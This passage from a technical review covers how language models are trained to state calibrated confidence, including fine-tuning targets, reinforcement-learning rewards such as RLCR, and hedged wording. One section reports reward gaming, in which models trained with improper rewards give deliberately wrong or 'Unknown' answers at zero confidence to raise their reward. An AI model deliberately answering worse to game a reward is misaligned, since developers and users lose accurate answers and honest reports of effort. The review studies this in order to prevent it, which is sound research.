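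Some evidence also suggests that GPT-3 already had useful information before the training. With 50 examples in its prompt and no change to its weights, it was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model. The researchers take this as tentative evidence that fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to express uncertainty it already had. But the information could just reflect how hard each question is, a possibility that a later section examines.

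GPT-3 and this kind of target are both long out of date. Questions outside arithmetic rarely come sorted into types of known difficulty, and newer methods build a target for each question or each answer.

### Success rates for single questions

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, before seeing any particular answer. They called this confidence P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The loss was a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction for that question was a probability of 20/30. The model gave its prediction through an extra numerical output rather than as text. The researchers also considered training it to write a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains.

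On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The AUROC and Brier scores measure how well P(IK) predicts whether more than half of the model's sampled answers to a question are right.

The model was poorly calibrated on other kinds of task, and mostly underconfident. It still ranked arithmetic problems very well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194. Adding arithmetic to the training lowered that score to 0.042. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave uniformly low confidence. Its AUROC was only 0.606 and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. A fixed recalibration map could have corrected much of the error on arithmetic, where the ranking was good, but not on LAMBADA.

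Training on three more kinds of task improved the ranking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that neither version was trained on. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) did respond to information in the prompt. The model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the model had been trained to make these estimates only on questions without accompanying text.

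Later methods replace the extra output with confidence written as text but still use success rates as labels. One objection is that very different situations can produce the same success rate. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, contrast a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times with one that gives ten different wrong answers. Both have a success rate of zero, but the first appears to hold a firm false belief, while the second appears to be guessing.

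Their replacement gives the first case a label of 25% and the second a label of 0%. When some of the samples are right, it raises the label if the wrong ones disagree with each other. If five of ten samples are right, the label is 50% when the five wrong answers are all the same and about 59% when they all differ.

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with confidence labels that assign 25%, rather than zero, to an answer that is never right. On questions like those in training, their Llama-3-8B model reached an ECE of 0.075, against 0.102 for the same method with plain success rates as labels. For Mistral-7B the figures were 0.078 and 0.148. The 25% label may help because the model can't distinguish a firm false belief from a firm true one well enough to learn to assign zero only to the false one.

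Another objection is that the success rate does not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. CalibSFT, the training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, mixes it with the right-or-wrong label:

$$c^* = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)\,y,$$

where $s$ is the success rate on the question, $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. In the multiplication example, "1,081" gets 80% and "1,071" gets 30%. With six of the first and four of the second, the labels still average 60%. The paper proves the general result: for any strictly proper scoring rule, the best single confidence for a question remains the model's true chance of answering it correctly.

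The paper's comparison of targets makes plain success rates look worse than they are, because the researchers kept exactly one right and one wrong answer for every question. Half of the answers were therefore right, however hard the question was. Measured against the answer key before any training, the success rates used as labels have an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.317. With right and wrong answers in their natural proportions, the same labels would have had a Brier score of about 0.18.

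In the full training data, 61% of the mixed labels were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solved many of the questions either every time or never. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of examples for each label value. They also trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct answers, but to learn confidence from all answers, including incorrect ones.

After CalibSFT alone on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's Brier score on general questions improved from 0.452 to 0.292, but its AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The examples made the model less overconfident without helping it tell right answers from wrong ones. CalibSFT is meant to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which the next section covers.

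Training on confidence labels can also change how a model answers. Jang, Choi and colleagues, in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned models on numerical confidence labels without any examples of self-checking. The models then wrote longer responses and checked their work when their confidence was low, and wrote shorter responses when it was high. Both accuracy and calibration improved on mathematics and science questions.

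### Training on graded answers

With a suitable loss, a developer can train directly on right-or-wrong marks without computing confidence labels. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answer questions from 16 datasets, and marked each answer to build a training set of about 20,000 examples. They then compared three ways of predicting the marks.

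The first method was a probe on the unchanged model's hidden state. The second combined the probe with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights alone. The third also used LoRA, but its confidence was the probability the model gave to "yes" when it was asked in words whether the answer was correct.

On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone beat methods that only prompt the model. On open-ended questions, good results also required changing the model's internal features. A thousand graded examples were enough to outperform the methods without training. Penalizing the fine-tuned model for drifting away from the original model's predictions reduced the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108 and barely changed AUROC.

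Kapoor and colleagues also set aside 2,000 examples for temperature scaling, so their method combines training with a post hoc map. The confidence is a probability that software has to read from the model, so a person chatting with the model would not see it. The models they used, from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families, are several generations old.

*ConfTuner* (2025) applies a similar idea to confidence that the model writes itself. The model first answers a question and then begins to state its confidence. At that point it has a logit $f_i$ for each possible confidence token $i$, from 0 to 100. The method ignores the rest of the vocabulary and turns these logits into probabilities:

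$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{N} e^{f_j}},$$

where $N = 100$. One version uses a scale from 0 to 9 instead. The training loss, called the tokenized Brier score, is

$$\ell(\pi, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

Each term is the squared error the model would make by writing token $i$, weighted by how likely it is to write it.

To see why this score is proper, let $q$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The earlier section on proper scoring rules showed that stating $p$ has an expected squared error of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The expected loss here is therefore

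$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} \pi_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}-q\right)^2 + q(1-q)\right].$$

This is a weighted average of the errors for the individual tokens. An average cannot be lower than its smallest term, so the best the model can do is put all its probability on the token with the smallest error, which is the one closest to $q$. (If two are equally close, either will do.)

If an answer has a two-in-three chance of being right, a model that always writes "67%" has an expected loss of about 0.22. A model that perfectly imitates right-or-wrong labels would write "100%" two thirds of the time and "0%" otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.44. The average stated confidence is the same, but the losses differ because a user sees only one token.

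The proof shows which behaviour has the lowest loss, but training may not reach it. Changing the logit $f_i$ affects the loss in proportion to $\pi_i$, so the logit for a confidence the model almost never writes changes very slowly at first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* derives this for reinforcement learning, and the algebra is the same here. This slow start is an obstacle for models that almost always state high confidence.

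*ConfTuner* reports results for three models trained on HotpotQA, whose questions usually take several steps to answer, and tested on new HotpotQA questions and four other datasets. Llama-3.1-8B improved most clearly. Its ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on HotpotQA, from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA and from 0.377 to 0.196 on TruthfulQA, but only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions leave the necessary steps unstated. Across all five datasets, its average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and its average AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less on HotpotQA, where its ECE fell only from 0.631 to 0.421.

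The method also needed little data and compute. It used 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. SaySelf, an earlier method that uses agreement between samples as its target, drew 100 answers for each of 90,000 questions. Its average ECE for the same Llama model was 0.249.

The choice of training questions still mattered. When the researchers trained Llama on school mathematics instead, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231. Training also lowered accuracy on some datasets, such as StrategyQA, where Llama's fell from 71.1% to 66.8%.

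The trained Llama model could also judge another model's answers. After training to assess GPT-4o's answers, it had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

Without this training, Llama's P(True) already ranked answers about as well as the trained model, with an average AUROC of 0.669 against 0.674, but its ECE was 0.343. Its main fault was therefore the level of its confidence, which a fixed map is designed to correct. *ConfTuner* doesn't test P(True) with such a map. It states that traditional post hoc methods cannot be applied directly to verbalized confidence, although several studies in the previous section did so successfully.

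But no increasing map could have raised the AUROC of Llama's written confidence from 0.592 to 0.674. The training made the written confidence about as good as a signal the model already had.

### Copying a fitted map into the weights

A developer can also fit a post hoc map first and then train the model to write the map's output. *Learning to Generate Verbalized Confidences*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, introduced this approach in a preliminary experiment with a small model. The confidence the model learned to write was related to its error rate on new questions. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedure in detail and tests it more widely.

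In one study, researchers drew 100 answers from a model for each of 20,000 questions and measured how often each distinct answer appeared. They fitted an isotonic map from this frequency to the observed accuracy, then rounded the corrected probabilities into five bands, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They then fine-tuned the model on its own answers with these phrases attached. The trained model states its confidence after generating only one answer, whereas the original procedure needed 100.

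For Llama-3.2-3B on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.545 when the model was simply asked for its confidence. The trained model was right on 83.3% of the answers it marked "high" or "very high", and on 65.3% of all answers. But on MMLU the training lowered the same model's accuracy from 61.3% to 53.2%. Hager and colleagues do not report ECE, because the five phrases have no exact numerical values.

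Training on uncorrected frequencies gave an AUROC of only 0.680 on SocialIQA, so the map accounted for a large part of the gain. This is surprising because an isotonic map never reverses the order of two answers. The rounding may explain the gain. If most frequencies are above 80%, most uncorrected examples contain the phrase "very high confidence", and the model has little variation to learn from. The map can spread the same answers over several phrases.

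The map did not help models that were already well calibrated. It slightly hurt FLAN-T5, which had seen the calibration questions in earlier training, lowering its AUROC from 0.883 to 0.873.

If this training worked perfectly, the model would write the same phrase that the developer's program would have printed after drawing 100 samples and applying the map. The calibration is trained in, because it is stored in the weights and the model states its confidence unaided. But the analyst chose the frequency as the input, fitted the curve and set the five bands.

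In the earliest method, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The label in each training example was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. Histogram binning, one of the post hoc methods in the previous section, also replaces each confidence with the accuracy of a group of answers, but it groups answers by confidence instead of by problem type.

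*ConfTuner* trains the model using only a right-or-wrong label for each answer and a proper scoring rule as the loss, with no target confidence to copy. Platt scaling also uses such labels and a proper scoring rule, but it adjusts only two parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts far more, and the model can use the whole question and answer, so the result is not limited to a function an analyst could have specified beforehand.

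A map copied into the weights is also harder to replace. If a separate map is wrong for a new set of questions, the developer can refit it in seconds with a few hundred marked answers. If the model has learned to write the map's output, the developer must build new examples and train the model again, or apply a second map to the confidence it states.

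## How can a reward make a model state calibrated confidence?

Supervised fine-tuning requires a target confidence for every training example. With reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't have to work out the right confidence, but does have to choose a reward that favours the right behaviour. The model writes a response, a program computes its reward, and training makes responses with high rewards more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question and raises the probability of those whose rewards are above the group's average.

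### Rewarding right answers alone

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is always the better choice. The model's stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so training does not correct a model that starts out overconfident.

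In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Amazon's AWS AI Labs compared this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning. They trained three Qwen3 models to choose between fixed options, and took the probability of the chosen option's token as the confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, supervised fine-tuning barely raised the smallest model's accuracy, from 67.5% to 68.6%, but cut its ECE from 0.299 to 0.074. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 73.7% but left ECE at 0.244. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which was 26.3% here, so the model trained with reinforcement learning was still close to certain about everything.

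Besides the reward, the two kinds of training differ in that the fine-tuned models wrote only the option, while the others reasoned first. Once a model has reasoned its way to an option, the token for that option is almost certain to come next. To check this, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different option. The model switched its choice in at least 92% of cases and again gave its choice almost all the probability. After reasoning, the token's probability mostly reflects which option the reasoning reached and reveals little about whether that option is right.

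Verbalized confidence has the same problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, rewarding only correct answers, then prompted it to state its confidence. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both cases the trained model's ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, because training had made it more uniformly certain of its answers.

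Training a model to use tools can raise or lower its stated confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured the confidence that Qwen2.5-3B stated on questions it got wrong with or without tools. On factual questions, its confidence averaged 88% without tools and 95% after reinforcement learning with a search engine. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the average fell from 97% to 87% after the model learned to run code, though 87% is still very high for wrong answers. They attribute the difference to the definite feedback from running code and the noise in search results.

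### Adding a penalty for the wrong confidence

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), keeps the reward for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The letter $q$ now stands for the confidence the model states, and $p$ for the answer's true chance of being right, the reverse of the earlier notation. The expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as before, so the expected reward is

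$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. The penalty for bad calibration therefore never makes a worse answer the better choice. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, and claiming certainty earns 0.40. An alternative answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09, and a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

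A finished answer is either right or wrong, but Damani and colleagues note that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which it is. In training, an answer's "true chance" of being right, $p$, amounts to how often answers are right when the model has the same information.

The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each supplied with paragraphs of text. The researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some questions deserved low confidence. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.37 and 0.50 for a model trained on right answers alone, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. RLCR also did slightly better than a separate 7-billion-parameter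 classifier trained to judge the other model's answers. When the training was on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for training on right answers alone, and accuracy was almost equal.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking for an analysis of uncertainty had little effect by itself. When the model rewarded only for right answers received the same instructions to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09, and it wrote less than half as much text.

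The proof describes the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach, and results vary between models. On HotpotQA, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B but a worse 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B, and AUROC was 0.58 for both. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison on mathematics with three models. In all three, RLCR gave better calibration but lower accuracy than rewarding correct answers alone. The accuracy gap was 0.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

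Lee and Lee's own method has the model state a second number, its confidence in its reasoning. For right answers it penalizes a gap between the two numbers, and for wrong answers it penalizes any confidence in the reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and cut ECE there from 0.22 to 0.18. But with the extra penalties, the model no longer maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating about 58% for the answer and 40% for the reasoning. Lowering stated confidence in this way may help in practice because these models tend to be overconfident.

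### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A developer might expect any proper scoring rule to work in place of the squared error. The logarithmic score is proper, and it is the loss that temperature scaling usually minimizes. As a reward, it adds $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Combined with a reward of 1 for being right, an honest answer with a 50% chance earns

$$0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19.$$

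If the model instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and states a confidence close to zero, its reward is about zero. Its confidence is then perfectly calibrated, and its reward is higher than the expected reward for trying to answer correctly. The same is true for every question on which its chance of being right is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could answer "−1" at zero confidence if unsure. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer "−1" almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its ECE was zero. With the RLCR reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. Under the logarithmic reward, guessing with that accuracy and stating a matching confidence would have earned about −0.30 on average, which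 is worse than the 0 earned by answering "−1".

The same collapse occurred on HotpotQA when the researchers rewarded calibration alone. They could prevent it by applying the reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence, not to the answer. But combining a logarithmic reward with the reward for right answers did not cause the collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5%, slightly lower than with RLCR, and they found no sign of gaming.

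Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are open to this kind of gaming, and showed that it does occur on practical datasets. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Both must be smooth functions. Their theorem says that honesty and best effort are optimal together exactly when three conditions hold:

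1. $\dfrac{f'(c)}{1-c} = -\dfrac{g'(c)}{c}$ at every confidence $c$.
2. This shared value, which we can call $m(c)$, is never negative.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one: $f(0) \ge g(0)$.

Under the first two conditions, a model maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual chance of being correct. For an answer with chance $p$ of being correct, the slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $c$ is $(p-c)\,m(c)$, so the expected reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$ and then falls.

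The third condition ensures that the reward encourages accuracy. An honest model's expected reward is $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$, which has slope $f(p) - g(p)$. Becoming more accurate therefore raises its expected reward as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones at the same confidence. Because $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence grows, the developer only has to check this at zero confidence.

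If $V$ decreases anywhere as accuracy rises, a model can earn more reward by answering worse. Suppose a model could be right 40% of the time, but the reward is higher for being right 20% of the time and stating 20% confidence. The model can then answer properly half the time, write gibberish the other half, and state 20% confidence on every answer. It earns the higher reward and is still calibrated, because 20% of its answers are right.

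A reward for right answers alone passes the test, since $m(c)$ is zero everywhere. It never rewards a wrong answer, but it gives the same reward whatever confidence the model states. Stating its true confidence is the model's single best choice if $m(c)$ is positive everywhere, as it is for RLCR, where $m(c)$ always equals 2.

The theorem also limits how heavily a developer can penalize bad calibration. If the squared error has weight $k$, then near zero confidence a right answer earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the third condition holds only for $k \le 1$. At $k = 2$, a model that reports its true chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is between zero and one half. If $p$ is 40%, trying to answer correctly and reporting that confidence earns −0.08 on average, which is less than the 0 the model would get for giving a deliberately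 wrong answer with zero confidence.

RLCR uses $k = 1$, the largest safe weight. Xuan and colleagues point out that right and wrong answers then earn the same reward when stated with zero confidence, which they suspect can make learning sensitive to the training data. They tried a weight of 1/3, and also a new reward that gives at least 1 for every right answer and at most 0 for every wrong one. The new reward has separate weights for the confidence terms of right and wrong answers. Tan and colleagues' first condition implies that it is proper only if the two weights are equal, in which case it is a rescaled version of the squared-error reward with $k$ below 1.

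Tan and colleagues tested the theory on three small models. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on their version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR ($k = 1$) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared error with $k = 2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
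| Logarithmic score, weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. With $k = 2$, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. By the end of training, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. Both unsafe rewards brought accuracy down to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They did little harm on the original HotpotQA, which is consistent with Damani and colleagues finding no gaming there.

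The logarithmic score is safe at the lower weight because gaming increases the reward only when the stated confidence is below about 0.5%, the lowest value the model could state. A developer who prefers the logarithmic score can therefore keep it by limiting how extreme the stated confidence may be. Shuford and colleagues described such a truncated logarithmic score in 1966.

These rewards count a refusal as a wrong answer, so an honest "I don't know" can be the same behaviour as gaming the reward. A medical service might well prefer "Unknown" to a guess with a 20% chance of being right. But a developer who uses a reward with $k = 2$ gets such refusals without choosing the confidence level below which the model refuses. The developer may also not notice them, because accuracy on easier questions can rise enough during training to hide the accuracy lost to refusals.

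### Leaning towards doubt or certainty

Many rewards satisfy the theorem, and if a model knows its exact chance of being right, the same stated confidence maximizes its expected reward under all of them. The rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence, and Tan and colleagues order them from lenient to severe. A hybrid at the severe end gives $c$ for a right answer and $c + \ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one.

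The next table applies their formulas to an answer with a 70% chance of being right. It gives the expected reward that the model loses by stating 90% or 50% instead:

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Underconfidence-4" | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

RLCR penalizes overstated and understated confidence equally. The hybrid penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points almost three times as much as understating it by the same amount, and its penalty for claiming certainty is unlimited. A model that cannot precisely estimate its chance of being right should therefore err toward understating its confidence.

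The trained models mostly followed this order. Those rewarded only for right answers were the most overconfident, and the bias shrank as the reward penalized overconfidence more heavily. The exception was on DeepMath-103K, where Qwen3-4B often wrote its answers in an invalid format. Both RLCR and the hybrid calibrated Qwen2.5-3B well on BigMath, an easier set of mathematics problems.

According to the theorem, the hybrid reward makes best effort optimal, but it can still be hard to learn from, and it lowered accuracy in at least one run. On the easy questions in DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B was right 33% of the time when trained with the hybrid and 53% of the time when trained with a reward for right answers alone.

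### Averaging over thresholds for answering

The RLCR reward also follows from a different starting point. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests for language models should state how confident a model must be before it answers. With a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. Answering is worthwhile when

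$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} \ge 0,$$

which simplifies to $p \ge t$.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried to train on this rule directly by putting a random threshold in each prompt and rewarding the model accordingly. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did not learn the rule. It refused about as often whatever the threshold was, and it refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carried no penalty.

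They then had the model state a confidence $q$ and left the choice to a program, which would accept the answer if $q$ was at least $t$. This makes it possible to compute the reward for every threshold at once and take the average. To keep the penalty finite near $t = 1$, multiply all three rewards by $2(1-t)$, which does not change the best choice at any threshold. A right answer now earns $2(1-t)$ and a wrong one $-2t$. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally common, only those up to $q$ count, and the averages are

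$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{(right)}, \qquad \int_0^q -2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{(wrong)}.$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. (Wu and colleagues' scaling also adds a constant at each threshold, but the constants average to zero.) The squared error therefore measures how well the stated confidence would serve a population of users who differ in how much risk they accept.

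The reward depends on the assumed population of users. Wu and colleagues also considered thresholds concentrated near 0 and 1, which represent users who want an answer however likely it is to be wrong and users who cannot tolerate a mistake. Averaging over these thresholds gives a logarithmic score, cut off at both ends and shifted so that right and wrong answers earn the same at the lowest confidence. The shift removes the incentive to give up. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that satisfies their theorem is a weighted average over thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Choosing a reward from their range, which runs from lenient to severe, is in effect choosing which users matter most.

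Wu and colleagues found another source of confidence that needs no special reward. PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward a response will get. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, that prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right, and it proved a strong baseline. But the estimate comes from the second network, so the model itself still doesn't state its confidence.

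### Confidences the model never tries

A reward can only act on what the model writes during training. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each question from their models before training, and between 95% and almost 100% of the responses gave the chosen option a probability above 0.99. There were therefore hardly any responses with lower confidence for training to make more common.

They therefore trained the probability of the option token directly. An added loss pushed the probability towards 100% when the answer was right and towards an even split between the options when it was wrong. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, this cut ECE from 0.244 to 0.160 without loss of accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning had reached 0.074. One reason for the gap may be that the loss is lowest when the model is overconfident. With two options, if answers are right 70% of the time, the target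 is 100% in 70% of cases and 50% in the rest, which averages 85%. The researchers chose the even split because pushing the probability lower could make the model write a different option from the one its reasoning supports.

Stated confidence has a similar bottleneck. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that, before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics questions. Even their wrong answers mostly came with one of a few high values.

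As with *ConfTuner*, training is slow to raise a confidence that the model rarely writes. If the model states value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the expected reward for that value is $u_i$ and the average over all values is $J$, the paper shows that the gradient for the value's logit $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 99 times out of 100 and 50% the other time. Stating 50% is clearly better, but the gradient in its favour is only 0.002. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be about 25 times as large. Sampling makes the problem worse, because with 32 responses per question, as in Damani and colleagues' runs, a value with a 1% probability is missing from nearly three quarters of the groups.

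During RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell but its AUROC stayed flat. The model kept using few distinct confidence values and shifted between them until its average confidence was about right. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Across all eight mathematics benchmarks, however, its AUROC was 0.824, compared with 0.719 before training, so RLCR still improved the ranking of answers somewhat, even though the model started with few distinct values.

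The paper's remedy is CalibSFT, the supervised stage from the previous section, which teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. Starting RLCR from the CalibSFT model instead of the original model reduced ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other kinds of question. AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.863. The supervised stage also improved average ECE and AUROC for four other reward-based methods, and average accuracy rose by more than one percentage point. CalibSFT requires an extra round of training, with 50 sampled responses for each question.

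Calibration was also better when the model could state its confidence on a finer scale. On mathematics, CalibSFT followed by RLCR reached an ECE of 0.159 when the model could choose only "low", "medium" or "high", and 0.086 when it could give confidences in steps of 0.01.

A narrow range of confidences before training might also explain why RLCR helped Qwen3-8B much less than Qwen2.5-7B in Damani and colleagues' experiments. Their Qwen2.5 model was a base model without instruction training, and after RLCR it used the full range of confidences. But they did not compare the spread of the two models' confidences before training, so this explanation is a guess.

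## Can calibration be trained into ordinary wording and long answers?

The rewards in the previous section require a single answer with a stated confidence, but much of what people read from language models has neither. A short biography may contain twenty claims, some solid and some doubtful, with only an occasional "probably" or "I think" to signal doubt. A fixed map cannot correct such a text directly, because the text has no single score to feed into it and readers do not agree on a number for "probably". Even if the map produced the right figure, say 58%, someone would still have to find words that mean 58% and put them in the right sentence.

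Researchers call the goal linguistic calibration: the confidence that ordinary wording conveys should match how often the claims are right.

### An outside judge and a steered chatbot

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters built for small talk. It answered only 4.8% of trivia questions correctly, but sounded confident in almost 30% of its answers.

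The first part of the remedy was a calibrator, a small network that took BlenderBot's hidden states as input and predicted the chance that its answer was right. It was trained on 50,000 marked answers and reached an ECE of 0.018. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a calibrator that predicted 5% for every answer would also have had an ECE close to zero.

The second part was a version of BlenderBot fine-tuned to follow a marker for whether to admit ignorance, hedge or sound confident. At first, changing the tone often changed the answer too. When the researchers asked for a confident tone, only 57% of the originally right answers stayed right. They then trained the model to reword a given answer while keeping its content, which raised the share to 88%.

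A program joined the two parts by requesting confident wording when the calibrator put the chance of a right answer above 37.5%, and a hedge otherwise. The original chatbot had answered 1,062 of 3,793 test questions confidently, and 13.7% of those answers were right. The steered chatbot answered only 72 confidently, and 38.9% of those were right. However, the number of right answers that sounded confident fell from about 145 to 28. Part of the gain in accuracy among confident answers came from hedging more. When the researchers requested a hedge every time, the few answers that still sounded confident were right 22.2% of the time.

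This system combines the two approaches. Training changed the chatbot's weights, but taught it only how to express doubt. The calibrator supplied the signal for when to do so. The calibrator didn't depend much on the chatbot's internal states, since a separate language model that read only the text predicted correctness about as well.

### Replacing one phrase with another

A post hoc method can also work on the phrases themselves. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) treats each phrase as a distribution over probabilities instead of a single number, because a phrase such as "high confidence" covers a range and people differ over where the range lies. An ordinary recalibration map doesn't work here, because slightly shifting the distribution for "maybe" produces one that matches no phrase people use. The paper's correction therefore maps phrases to phrases.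 For example, it might change a randomly chosen 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe".

They first tried it on radiologists, comparing 2,662 chest X-ray reports with the more detailed CT scans of the same patients. For edema (excess fluid), the map's advice was to write "may" in place of "present" or "likely". A radiologist dictating a report can follow that advice but would get little help from a Platt curve.

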